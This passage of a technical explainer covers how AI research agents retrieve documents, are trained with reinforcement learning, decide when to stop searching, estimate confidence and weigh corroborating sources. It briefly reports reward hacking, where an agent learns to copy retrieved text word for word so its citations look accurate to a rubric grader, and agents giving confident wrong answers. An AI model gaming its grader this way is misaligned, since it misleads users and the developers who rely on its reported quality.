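where E turns a text into a vector and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. AgentIR replaces E(q) with E(τ, q), where τ is the thought. In the example of the backroom studio, the thought said that the agent was looking for a composer, that an earlier search had identified the composer's award as a Grammy, and that the style was probably progressive house. With that information in the vector, video game studios no longer match.

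An ordinary embedding model isn't trained to weigh a long thought against a short query, so Chen, Ma and colleagues trained one on 5,238 searches by Tongyi DeepResearch. For each search, a language model given the correct final answer ranked the candidate documents. Training moved the vector for the thought and query closer to that of the top document and further from those of the bottom seven.

The table shows results on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the BrowseComp test in which agents search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of searches in brackets.

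| Retriever | Tongyi DeepResearch | gpt-oss-120B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 34% (33) | 36% (31) | 33% (42) |
| Embedding model, query only | 49% (31) | 48% (29) | 50% (35) |
| The same with the thought added, untrained | 56% (29) | 51% (28) | 51% (34) |
| The same with training, query only | 59% (28) | 59% (27) | 57% (33) |
| AgentIR (thought and training) | 66% (26) | 67% (24) | 65% (30) |

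When Tongyi DeepResearch could also open full documents, AgentIR's score rose to 68%. A conventional embedding model twice AgentIR's size reached 52%, and keyword search reached 37%. The agents got more questions right with fewer searches, which suggests that many of their searches had failed because the retriever misinterpreted a reasonable query. But an agent that relies on a commercial search engine can't swap its retriever, so it has to put all the relevant context into the query.

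Including the whole history helped no more than including just the current thought. With as many earlier thoughts, queries and documents as would fit, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 60%, hardly better than with the query alone. The current thought already repeated more than 40% of the clues found so far, and older thoughts mostly added wrong guesses, such as countries and artists that the agent had since ruled out.

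ITER uses a different selection from the history, consisting of the user's question, the current thought, the current query and all earlier queries, but not the documents. It is meant to rank each document by how much it would add to what the agent has already read, so even a highly relevant page should rank lower once the agent has opened it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that has to find which basketball player from Kobe Bryant's 1996 draft class returned to the team that first drafted him and then won the Most Valuable Player award in consecutive seasons. The answer is Steve Nash. The agent's first search leads to Bryant, who won the award only once. It then searches the whole draft class and finds Allen Iverson, who also won it once, so it adds "point guard" to the query. A retriever that receives only this third query puts pages about Bryant and Iverson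 near the top again, because they match most of its words. ITER ranks a page that the agent hasn't read yet above them.

To train ITER, the team ran Tongyi DeepResearch on 10,000 questions with each of four retrievers and kept the 20,893 runs that ended in a correct answer. For each search, they labeled documents as good results if the agent opened them next and found them useful. They labeled useful documents that the agent had already opened as bad results, and weighted them three times as heavily as useless documents. When they left these already-read documents out of the training data, the agent's score on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 49.2% to 43.5%.

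The main comparison was with LRAT, a retriever that also learned from agents' runs but receives only the current query. ITER did better with all six agents tested, by an average of 15% in relative terms on BrowseComp-Plus and 7% on an easier set of questions. Against AgentIR at the same size, it won seven of twelve comparisons and lost five, and none of the differences was statistically significant. (AgentIR's scores here were much lower than in its own paper, partly because the agents received shorter excerpts.)

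Adding the text of earlier documents also hurt ITER. In both papers, the current thought mattered most on hard questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, the thought and current query alone gave 48.1%, only a point below the full version of ITER. On the easier questions, the user's question and the earlier queries mattered more, and adding them raised the score from 72.0% to 79.3% without the thought.

### Learning to search from the final answer

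Better retrievers don't change the agent's own behaviour. Developers change that with reinforcement learning. The model works through the same question several times from start to finish, and the runs differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program scores each run's answer, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text it wrote in the better runs more likely.

In a common version called GRPO, the strength of the adjustment for run i is

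Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is the run's score, r̄ the average score of the group, and σ the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Suppose four runs look for the cost of Aldermere Baths and only the first gets it right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The first run gets a value of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. If all four runs succeed or all four fail, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

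Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned to search by trial and error. It practised on questions with short answers, searching a local copy of Wikipedia, and received a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 if not. The model could learn which changes to a failed query led to correct answers, so nobody had to write rules for when to broaden or reword one.

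Rewarding only the final answer takes little work and is hard to dispute, but it treats every step in a run alike. If the first run on Aldermere Baths contained three pointless queries before the good one, training makes all four more likely. Over many runs this partly evens out, because pointless queries also turn up in failed runs. An answer-only reward also reinforces right answers that the model already knew, even if it never searched. Pezzuti and colleagues found that the smaller version of Search-R1 made only 296 searches for about 7,400 questions. Guessing may have been the easiest habit for that model to learn. Some developers therefore also reward the evidence behind an answer.

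### Rewards for whole reports

Exact matching can't score a report, and a model trained only on short answers writes poor reports. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested Search-R1 on four sets of science, health and general research questions that need long answers. It averaged 14.9 points out of 100, while a newer model of similar size that retrieved passages once and answered from them averaged 36.5.

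DR Tulu, an open agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, learned from long answers instead. Its reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the question. A second language model gave the answer y a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion rₖ, and the score was

S = Σ wₖ · mark(rₖ, y) / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of the criterion. Weights can be negative, to penalise faults, and the sum in the denominator includes only the positive ones.

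When a model writes a fixed rubric from memory, the criteria tend to be vague. Only 22% of such criteria named something specific that the answer should contain, compared with 56% when the model searched the web first. The agent may also learn to exploit a fixed rubric, for instance by copying retrieved text word for word so that its citations look accurate.

Shao and colleagues let the scoring rubric change during training. At each step, a language model compared the agent's latest answers to a question, along with the text they had retrieved, and wrote new criteria for strengths and faults that the current list didn't cover. In one trial, the agent had to write a survey paper, and some of its answers contained irrelevant Python code, which nobody had foreseen. The language model soon added a criterion against code, and the code became rarer. To keep the list short, the system dropped added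 criteria on which all the answers scored the same and kept those on which the scores varied most.

Before reinforcement learning, DR Tulu was trained on about 16,000 example runs by GPT-5, because a model that can't yet search or cite produces nothing worth rewarding. After training on the examples alone, it averaged 53.9 on the four tests. Reinforcement learning raised this to 63.7, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. DR Tulu costs an estimated $0.0019 per question, compared with about $1.80 for Deep Research. The tests also use rubrics, so they closely resemble the tasks DR Tulu was trained on.

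The model also learned to choose its database. On questions about scientific literature, it sent 90% of its searches to an index of research papers, while on general questions it used web search and page fetches about 55% of the time. It learned much less about persisting with a search. Shao and colleagues allowed it ten tool calls per question, but it used an average of 4.3 on one of the science tests. So the higher scores probably come more from better reports than from better recovery from failed searches.

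### Practising in a simulated web

Searching the live web during training is slow and expensive. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on December 1, 2026, one attempt at a research question often takes more than 100 searches, and a training run can involve about 10 million. Search companies also limit how many requests a customer can make per second, so beyond a certain point more computing power doesn't speed up training.

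In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a search agent on stored web pages instead of the live web. Their system, DR-Anything, starts from a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or users' questions. A research agent explores the collection from each seed and writes a question and a way to check the answer. The system then predicts which queries an agent would send when working on that question, runs them once on the real web, and stores the pages it finds. The agent being trained searches only these stored pages, many of which are related to the question but don't answer it.

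The team built three such environments, for general web research, company filings and scientific literature. In their comparison, search fees were $17.52 in simulation and $4,548 on the live web, and each run spent 0.8 seconds waiting for results in simulation, compared with 186 on the live web. Training in simulation also improved performance on the live web. In the team's tests there, the model trained in simulation got 38.2% right, compared with 35.4% for a model trained on the live web and 27.5% for the untrained model.

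The cheaper searches allowed much longer practice runs, with up to 150 tool calls. The finished model, DR-Tulu2-4B, has 4 billion parameters and learned entirely by reinforcement learning, without example runs from a stronger model. It averaged 49.3 across ten research tests, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent and 50.2 for a general model nearly 100 times the size of DR-Tulu2-4B.

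Chen, Faria and colleagues report that agents trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently, and then did better on the live web, than agents trained with a stronger one, a result they call surprising. A likely explanation is that a weak retriever fails more often, so the runs that earn a reward are mostly those in which the agent tried again with a better query. An agent that nearly always finds the right page at once gets little practice in recovering from a failed search.

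This kind of practice prepares an agent for some causes of failure better than others. DR-Anything writes its questions from documents that an agent has already found, so each question should have an answer somewhere in the collection. The agent can learn to reword a query or drop a constraint, because those repairs lead to the answer and the reward. But it gets no practice with false premises or missing records, where it should report the problem. An agent trained only on answerable questions has an incentive to try another query when it gets the journalist's question about a vote in March 2021.

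## How does it decide that it has found enough?

An agent that has an answer can nearly always run one more search. Whether it should depends on how much the search is likely to improve the answer and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Let p be the probability that the current answer is right, p′ the expected probability after one more search, L the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of the search. Another search is worthwhile if

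(p′ − p) × L > c

The left side is the expected reduction in loss from error. Suppose the agent looking for the cost of Aldermere Baths is 70% sure that it is £14.6 million, and one more search would make it 78% sure. If an error counts as a loss of 10 and a search as a loss of 0.5, the search reduces the expected loss from error by 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, so the agent should run it. If the next search would only raise the probability from 78% to 82%, the reduction would be 0.4, and the agent should stop.

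The smallest worthwhile gain is c / L, or five percentage points here. For a user who will copy the figure into a grant application, the loss from an error might be 100, and a gain of half a percentage point would be enough.

The rule can stop a run too soon because it covers only the next search. In the search for Veldmoor's subsidence report, finding the reference number did not improve the answer, but it led to the minutes that settled the question. If two searches together raise the probability by 0.2, they save 2 and use 1, even though the first saves nothing on its own. An agent should therefore apply the rule to short plans as well as single queries.

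### How agents stop in practice

An agent can't apply the rule exactly, because it doesn't know p or p′ and users seldom say how much a mistake would harm them. The cost of searching is easier to work out. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds the price of the tool calls to the price of the tokens, since the model has to read whatever a search returns. In place of the unknown quantities, developers rely on simpler signals.

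| Method | The run ends when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgment | The model writes an answer instead of another query | It may feel sure too early, or never |
| A budget | The run reaches a limit on steps, time or money | The limit takes no account of the question |
| A coverage checklist | Every item on the list has evidence | The list may leave something out |
| A second model | A separate model accepts the evidence or the answer | It may make the same mistakes |
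| Repeated results | Several searches in a row bring nothing new | Bad queries also bring nothing new |

Usually the model decides when to stop, within a budget. *HALT* (2026) turns the reasoning steps that an answer needs into a checklist of claims, and a second model checks whether the retrieved text covers them. For the journalist's question about Aldermere Baths, the claims might be that the council voted on a certain date and that a paper presented to the councillors gave an estimate. HALT reduced redundant searching with little loss of accuracy, but its main tests used a closed collection of documents and small models, and the effect was already slight at 7 billion parameters. A checklist also suits a chain of facts better than an open-ended report, where nobody can list all the necessary claims in advance.

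### Stopping too early

Yu and colleagues found that agents often stop too early on questions that require a complete list or a count. If a user asks how many pools Veldmoor has closed since 2000, an agent that has found three closures has no sign that there was a fourth.

Shopping agents make a similar mistake. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested them in online shops designed to steer their choices. In the hardest version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, and each time it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product instead of the best one. Agents often wrote that they had searched enough, whether they succeeded or failed. Stopping after a few good options is sensible if the first results are a fair sample, but anyone who controls the ranking can exploit this habit.

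*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that agents often finished early even though their instructions allowed more tool calls. One remedy is budget forcing, which gives the agent a further budget after its first answer and tells it to try other approaches.

But stopping after only a few searches is not usually a sign of a wrong answer. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BrowseComp*, gave ten models up to ten searches per question to find obscure facts on the Korean web. Nine of the models searched more on average when they were wrong. GPT-5.5, for example, averaged 9.2 searches for wrong answers and 7.1 for right ones. The exception was A.X-4.0, which averaged 1.4 searches when it was wrong and 2.4 when it was right, which suggests that it gave up too easily.

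### Searching too long

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, for which human annotators have marked the documents that contain useful evidence. Between 78% and 94% of searches added no new evidence. Agents mostly found their evidence early in a run, and runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as those that ended in a right one. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, typically made 14 searches per question, while the least accurate made 33.

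A limit of 20 searches would have kept at most 86% to 92% of an agent's right answers, depending on the agent. This estimate comes from finished runs and assumes that an agent stopped early would have given the same answer.

Hard questions lead to both long searches and mistakes, so the link between the two does not show that long searches cause mistakes. In 48% to 64% of the wrong runs, the agent never found a document containing the answer. It was right to continue under the stopping rule, but it needed better queries. In other runs, the agent kept searching after finding a document containing the answer, and a stopping method would help only in those runs.

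An agent may also recognise that a search is failing and keep searching anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to eight actions to answer questions that require two Wikipedia passages. In some runs, they replaced every search result with a paragraph about something else. They asked each agent whether the latest result was useful, but did so in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question never appeared in the run itself. The agents called the irrelevant results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions.

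Often the model could have answered correctly but didn't. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row, and it answered only one of those questions. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Giving the agents more information did little to fix this. When the prompt stated the budget, the three smaller models mostly waited for their last action before answering. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without making them more accurate. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt or stating a price for each call worked only partly. Forcing the agent to answer after five useless results in a row worked consistently. It raised the share of right answers by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for five of the models, averaged over several patterns of failure, including sources that recovered.

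The test did not penalize guessing, because giving no answer counted the same as giving a wrong one. In real research, an unsourced answer from memory can be worse than no answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents ignore their own judgments than that they should answer after five failures.

Training is a likely cause. *SAAS* (2026) trained a search agent by rewarding only its final answer and found that redundant searching rose to about 50% on the paper's measure. Such a reward sets c to zero, so searching again is worthwhile whenever it might help even slightly. Adding a fixed penalty for each search did not reliably solve the problem, because how much a model needs to search changes as it learns.

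### How much the budget matters

Small budgets are not enough for strong models on hard questions, although the experiments so far might suggest otherwise. *BrowseComp*, a set of results from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, varies the maximum number of search turns while keeping the model fixed. The table gives some of its 2026 results, with the cost per question in brackets. The last column applies the stopping rule to these figures to show how much a wrong answer must cost before moving from 5 turns to 25 is worthwhile.

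| Model and search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Perplexity | 35.8% ($0.14) | 66.5% ($0.51) | 89.0% ($0.99) | $2.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity | 46.3% ($0.20) | 65.2% ($0.29) | 82.4% ($0.50) | $1.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Parallel | 20.0% ($0.005) | 35.2% ($0.007) | 69.1% ($0.060) | $0.16 |

For Claude Opus 5, the larger budget adds 22.5 percentage points for 48 cents, or about $2.13 per additional correct answer. Almost any professional use would justify that cost. But small budgets score low partly because some runs don't finish. In one example from OpenRouter, the agent used its only turn on two broad searches and ended without an answer, which scores zero.

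But a larger budget doesn't help every model. When Lee and colleagues raised the limit from 10 searches to 20 on a sample of 100 questions, one model's correct answers fell from 29 to 28 and another's rose from 12 to 16. Easier questions need fewer searches. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 searches on ordinary factual questions, and its accuracy levelled off after about seven.

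### How to estimate confidence

To use the stopping rule, an agent must estimate p, the probability that its answer is right. The simplest method is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any model and takes almost no extra compute, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the number can change with the wording of the request.

Another method is to run the agent several times and count how often it reaches the same answer. If seven runs out of ten give £14.6 million as the cost of Aldermere Baths, the estimated chance that this figure is right is 70%. Ten runs take ten times as much computing as one, and they may agree because they all make the same mistake.

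A third estimate comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token as it writes. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains why these can mislead. A model may assign a high probability to the next word even when it has little information about the fact it is stating, and averaging the probabilities over a long run can hide a single doubtful step. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities.

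Developers can also train a small program to predict success from features of the trace. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the number of steps, patterns in their length, and how confidence changes between them. The training requires past runs with known outcomes.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared several of these methods. Token probabilities were the least reliable sign that a run had succeeded, and features of the trace usually did better. The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, gave the best results in all nine combinations of model and test, but outsiders can read them only in open models.

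A model's stated confidence can be useful even when it is far too high. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two open models for their confidence in their answers to BrowseComp questions. Answers given with 90% to 94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time. But answers given with less than 70% confidence were almost never right, and those given with more than 95% were right more than twice as often as the average.

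The team had the agent start a question afresh, up to ten times, if its stated confidence fell below a threshold. On BrowseComp, gpt-oss-120b got 52.1% right with an average of 3.8 attempts, compared with 47.5% for a majority vote over ten. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 41.3% with 5.7 attempts, compared with 36.7%. The team chose the threshold using separate questions, so the method did not depend on the stated confidence being accurate.

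### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The examiner sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

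ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf_b is the bin's average confidence. The table gives a worked example with 100 made-up answers.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 8 (40%) | 10 points | 2 |
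| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 15 (50%) | 20 points | 6 |
| 80–100% | 50 | 90% | 30 (60%) | 30 points | 15 |
| All | 100 | 76% | 53 (53%) | | ECE = 23 |

The formula leaves out the direction of each gap, so an underconfident agent could also have an ECE of 23. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident. In the example, this difference is 76 − 53 = 23, which equals the ECE because the agent is overconfident in every bin.

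A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful either. An agent that gave 53% confidence to all 100 answers would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could tell from its numbers which answers to check.

### How well calibrated research agents are

According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the original BrowseComp paper (2025) reported that models with search tools were worse calibrated than models without them. Later tests of the same type found large differences between systems. The figures below come from *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese version; *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025); and K-BrowseComp.

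| Test | System | Right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH, April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 43% | 9 points |
| | Perplexity Research | 23% | 53 points |
| BrowseComp-Plus, August 2025 | GPT-5 | 70% | 9 points |
| | GPT-4.1 | 35% | 55 points |
| K-BrowseComp, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 46% | 32 points |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30% | 18 points |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11% | 57 points |

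GPT-5.5's higher error doesn't show that it is worse calibrated than GPT-5, because GPT-5.5 faced different questions and could run only ten searches. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that overconfidence grew as questions got harder, so a calibration figure from one test may be a poor guide to calibration on other kinds of question. The most accurate model isn't always the best calibrated, as the results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro show.

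Developers can train for calibration directly. Xuan and colleagues gave small search agents a reward that depended on both the answer and the stated confidence q, from 0 to 1. In one version, the reward was

R = correct − λ(q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much calibration counts. With λ = 1, a wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −0.81, while one at 10% scores −0.01. But a right answer at zero confidence then scores 0, no better than a wrong one, so the team also designed a reward that always puts right answers well ahead. Training of this kind reduced ECE by up to 68% in relative terms, and the best version kept accuracy competitive.

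### Does browsing raise confidence more than accuracy?

Xuan and colleagues also compared the same small model without tools, with search, and after training to search. On one set of factual questions, its accuracy rose from 15.5% without tools to 34.3% with search and 43.1% after training. On questions it got wrong in all three conditions, its average confidence rose from 88% to 90% and then 95%. But its confidence in wrong answers to maths problems fell when it had a tool for running code.

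In this experiment, accuracy probably rose more than confidence. The model was already so sure of its wrong answers that its average confidence had little room to rise, while its accuracy increased by nearly 28 percentage points. But it became more confident in the answers that were still wrong, which is where a user most needs a warning.

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested larger commercial models on 783 questions about past facts, with and without web search.

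| Model | Right, without → with search | Calibration error, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% → 84.6% | 10 → 27 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% → 74.7% | 14 → 26 points |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% → 90.7% | 10 → 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 86.8% | 8 → 21 points |

Kale concludes that search makes the models systematically overconfident, but overconfidence can't fully explain these numbers. GPT-5 got 90.7% right with search, so its calibration error would have been only 9.3 points even if it had been 100% confident in every answer. The rest of the error must come from right answers that it gave with too little confidence, unless the two columns cover different sets of questions. The results support the weaker conclusion that a model's stated confidence becomes less reliable once it can search, even as its answers improve.

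### Questions with no findable answer

Sometimes no further search can raise p, because the answer doesn't exist or isn't online. The agent has to tell this apart from a poor search, but it can't directly see whether its hypothesis or its wording was at fault (*LexiHorizon*, 2026).

An empty result is stronger evidence that a record doesn't exist if the search was likely to find it had it existed. Suppose the agent starts with a 50% probability that the record exists. If the search would find an existing record 90% of the time, an empty result lowers that probability to 9%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%.

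An agent can estimate how thorough a search is by looking for something that should be there. Suppose it finds no pool vote in the council's online minutes for March 2021. If a newspaper reported a vote on bus fares that month, the agent can search the same minutes for that vote. If it finds the bus vote, the absence of a pool vote is some evidence that there wasn't one, but if it doesn't, the archive may not cover 2021. A complete agenda for the March meeting that didn't list the pool would be stronger and more direct evidence that there was no vote.

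Trying a second source also helps, but not every agent does this. When Zhang and colleagues offered a backup search tool, two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result. By its fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to it for only 17% of questions.

Xie and colleagues tested nine models, with and without search, on a collection of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. An unanswerable question might concern something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could be the country or the US state). The right response to these was to abstain, which included expressing doubt or asking for clarification as well as saying "I don't know".

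| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstained: answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Abstained: false premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Abstained: missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| Cost per correct response, in token equivalents | 382 | 765 |

Search made the models better at answering and worse at abstaining. Much of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose overall abstention rate fell from 61% to 28%. Without it, the average falls only from about 53% to 50%. The low scores on questions with missing context are more worrying, because the models directly answered more than 70% of these questions, with or without search.

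Models were better at abstaining when the search results included negative evidence, such as a page stating that the answer is unknown or the premise false. Often no such page exists, because people rarely write about events that didn't happen, such as a vote that was never held. More searching didn't make up for the missing evidence. As o4-mini's limit rose from 0 to 19 searches, it abstained less and less often on the unanswerable questions.

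Some agents have instructions never to abstain. The prompt in BrowseConf tells the model to assume that every question has an answer and forbids it to report that it found none. That makes sense for a test in which every question has an answer, but it would be harmful in a product.

In one test, people gave up more readily than the model did. Lee and colleagues gave four Korean speakers 60 of their questions, all answerable, with 30 minutes for each. They got 9 right and 7 wrong and gave no answer to 44. On the same questions, GPT-5.5 got 26 right and 24 wrong and gave no answer to 10. When they answered, the people were right 56% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 52% of the time. The model gave nearly three times as many right answers as the people, but also more than three times as many wrong ones.

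## When do several sources count as more than one?

An agent that finds the same figure on a second page should become surer of it only if that page got the figure independently, though agents usually become surer anyway. In the example from Veldmoor, a newspaper article and the finance committee's paper both put the cost of Aldermere Baths at £14.6 million. If the reporter copied the figure from the paper, they share a root source, which is the original record, study or statement from which other pages take a claim. An audit with the same figure is a second root source if the auditors added up the invoices themselves, but not if they took the figure from the committee's paper.

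### Searching several places

Looking in more than one place gives an agent a better chance of finding a second root source. One run can cover the open web, scholarly databases and a user's private files, but each needs its query in a different form. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes an agent for systematic reviews, which aim to find every study on a question. The agent writes a Boolean query, which joins alternative terms with OR and required topics with AND:

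("swimming pool" OR "leisure centre") AND (subsidence OR settlement)

It then adapts the query to the syntax of each database, such as PubMed, the main free index of medical papers. It logs the query, the number of results and any errors for each database, so a reader can tell an empty result from a failed request.

Elicit's review tool searches PubMed, its own collection of 138 million papers, a registry of clinical trials and the customer's private databases. It runs keyword queries and also searches by meaning, a method Elicit concedes is less transparent and harder to reproduce.

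### Merging the results

Each search returns its own ranked list, and the scores behind the lists aren't comparable. A keyword engine might give its top page 23.7 and an embedding model might give the same page 0.81. Many systems therefore ignore the scores and merge the lists by rank. The usual method is reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced in 2009. The merged score of a document d is

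score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rankᵢ(d))

where rankᵢ(d) is the document's position in list i and k is a constant, usually 60. The sum covers only the lists that contain the document. Suppose the agent searches the web and the council's own register for the cost of the pool:

| Document | Web rank | Register rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance committee paper | 5 | 1 | 1/65 + 1/61 = 0.0318 |
| Audit | 8 | 2 | 1/68 + 1/62 = 0.0308 |
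| Press release | 1 | – | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| Newspaper article | 2 | – | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

The committee paper comes first although the web search ranked it fifth. Because k is large, first place adds less than 2% more to the score than second place, while appearing in another list can nearly double it. With two lists, any document in the top 61 of both scores higher than a document that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other.

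Cormack and colleagues found that the merged ranking was consistently better than any single system's ranking. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) cites documentation of the method from Elastic, Microsoft and other suppliers of search software, though the paper is about cases in which merging makes the results worse.

A high merged score means that several searches found a document, which suggests that the document is relevant but not that it is true. *IteraSim RAG* (2026) merges four lists of results, which come from searching the same store of documents with four wordings of one question, so a false page that fits the question well would rank high in all four.

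### Removing duplicates

After merging, the system removes repeated items. *IteraSim RAG* treats two passages as the same if their first 120 characters match. *ReviewPilot* compares titles and authors and drops near matches, unless the records have different official identifiers. Five search tools in a cardiology test returned 670 references in total, but only 316 were distinct (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*).

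Deduplication doesn't remove different documents that report the same evidence. A clinical trial may produce one paper on its main result and another on side effects, each with its own identifier. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, examined a review of breast reconstruction that covered 41 publications but only 35 studies. An agent that counts publications would give some of those studies too much weight.

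### How much an AI search finds

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. Librarians who search for systematic reviews put recall first and accept thousands of irrelevant results, which people then screen by hand.

Lau and Golder repeated the searches for four published reviews with Elicit in early 2025. Elicit's average recall was 39.5%, against 94.5% for the original searches. Its precision was 41.8%, against 7.55%, but this comparison is skewed in Elicit's favor because its precision was measured after it had screened the results, while that of the original searches was measured before any screening. Of the 91 studies that Elicit failed to find, 76 were in the database it searches, so it missed most of them because of how it ranked papers. It also found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had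 missed.

Chatbots in ordinary use find about as much. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots for the original studies on 20 medical questions. The questions came from new reviews by Cochrane, which is known for rigorous systematic reviews. In July 2026, the average response cited 39.2% of the studies that Cochrane had included. ChatGPT reached 63%, Claude 37% and Gemini 17%, though Gemini cited fewer than four studies per response, too few to score well. All 720 responses together cited 74% of the studies. ChatGPT's responses included 303 of those 328 studies, so the other two chatbots added only 25. The chatbots were not in their deep research modes, which might have found more.

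Two other evaluations give very different figures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarises 18 studies of 22 tools, many of them now old, and reports a median recall of 17%. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues) reports 95% across 888 Cochrane reviews.

| Evaluation | What it tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
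| Adam | 22 tools (median) | 17% | 7% |
| Lau and Golder | Elicit, four reviews | 39.5% | 41.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Three chatbots, 20 reviews | 39.2% | 61.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | An AI workflow, 888 reviews | 95.0% | Not reported |

Tang and colleagues, who work at Pfizer and Elicit, used the title of each published review as the query, which is more specific than what most users type. They don't report precision for the search stage, and a search can reach almost any recall if it returns enough papers. Their result suggests that a good query can find the right studies if the list of results is long, but it doesn't show that a short list of citations is complete.

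Agents that search repeatedly do somewhat better than a single search, but still miss most relevant papers. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), the agents' first 100 results contained 27% to 31% of the relevant papers, compared with 21% for the best single search. The best deep research agent in *TaxoBench* (2026) found 21% of the papers experts had cited, and a retest with newer agents reached only 25%. Follow-up searches may add little because they query the same index. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), the first search supplied about two thirds of the relevant papers an agent saw.

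Better instructions can greatly improve the search queries a model writes. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) had a model write Boolean queries for 81 reviews. Average recall rose from 62% to 87% when a more careful prompt first extracted the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. The test left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 papers, which are probably the harder ones.

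### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose a source is four times as likely to report a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. The source then favours the claim 4 to 1. For independent sources, the odds multiply:

final odds = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂

If a claim starts at even odds and two independent sources each favour it 4 to 1, the odds become 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second source copies the first, it would repeat it whether or not the claim were true, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. Counting several pages that share one root source as independent support is called false corroboration. Ten copies of one report, counted as independent, would give odds of about a million to one, when the right probability is still 80%.

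Many sources are neither copies nor fully independent. Suppose the newspaper copies the committee's figure half the time without checking, and otherwise makes a check that would confirm a true figure 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. The article then agrees with the committee's paper with probability

- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the figure is true
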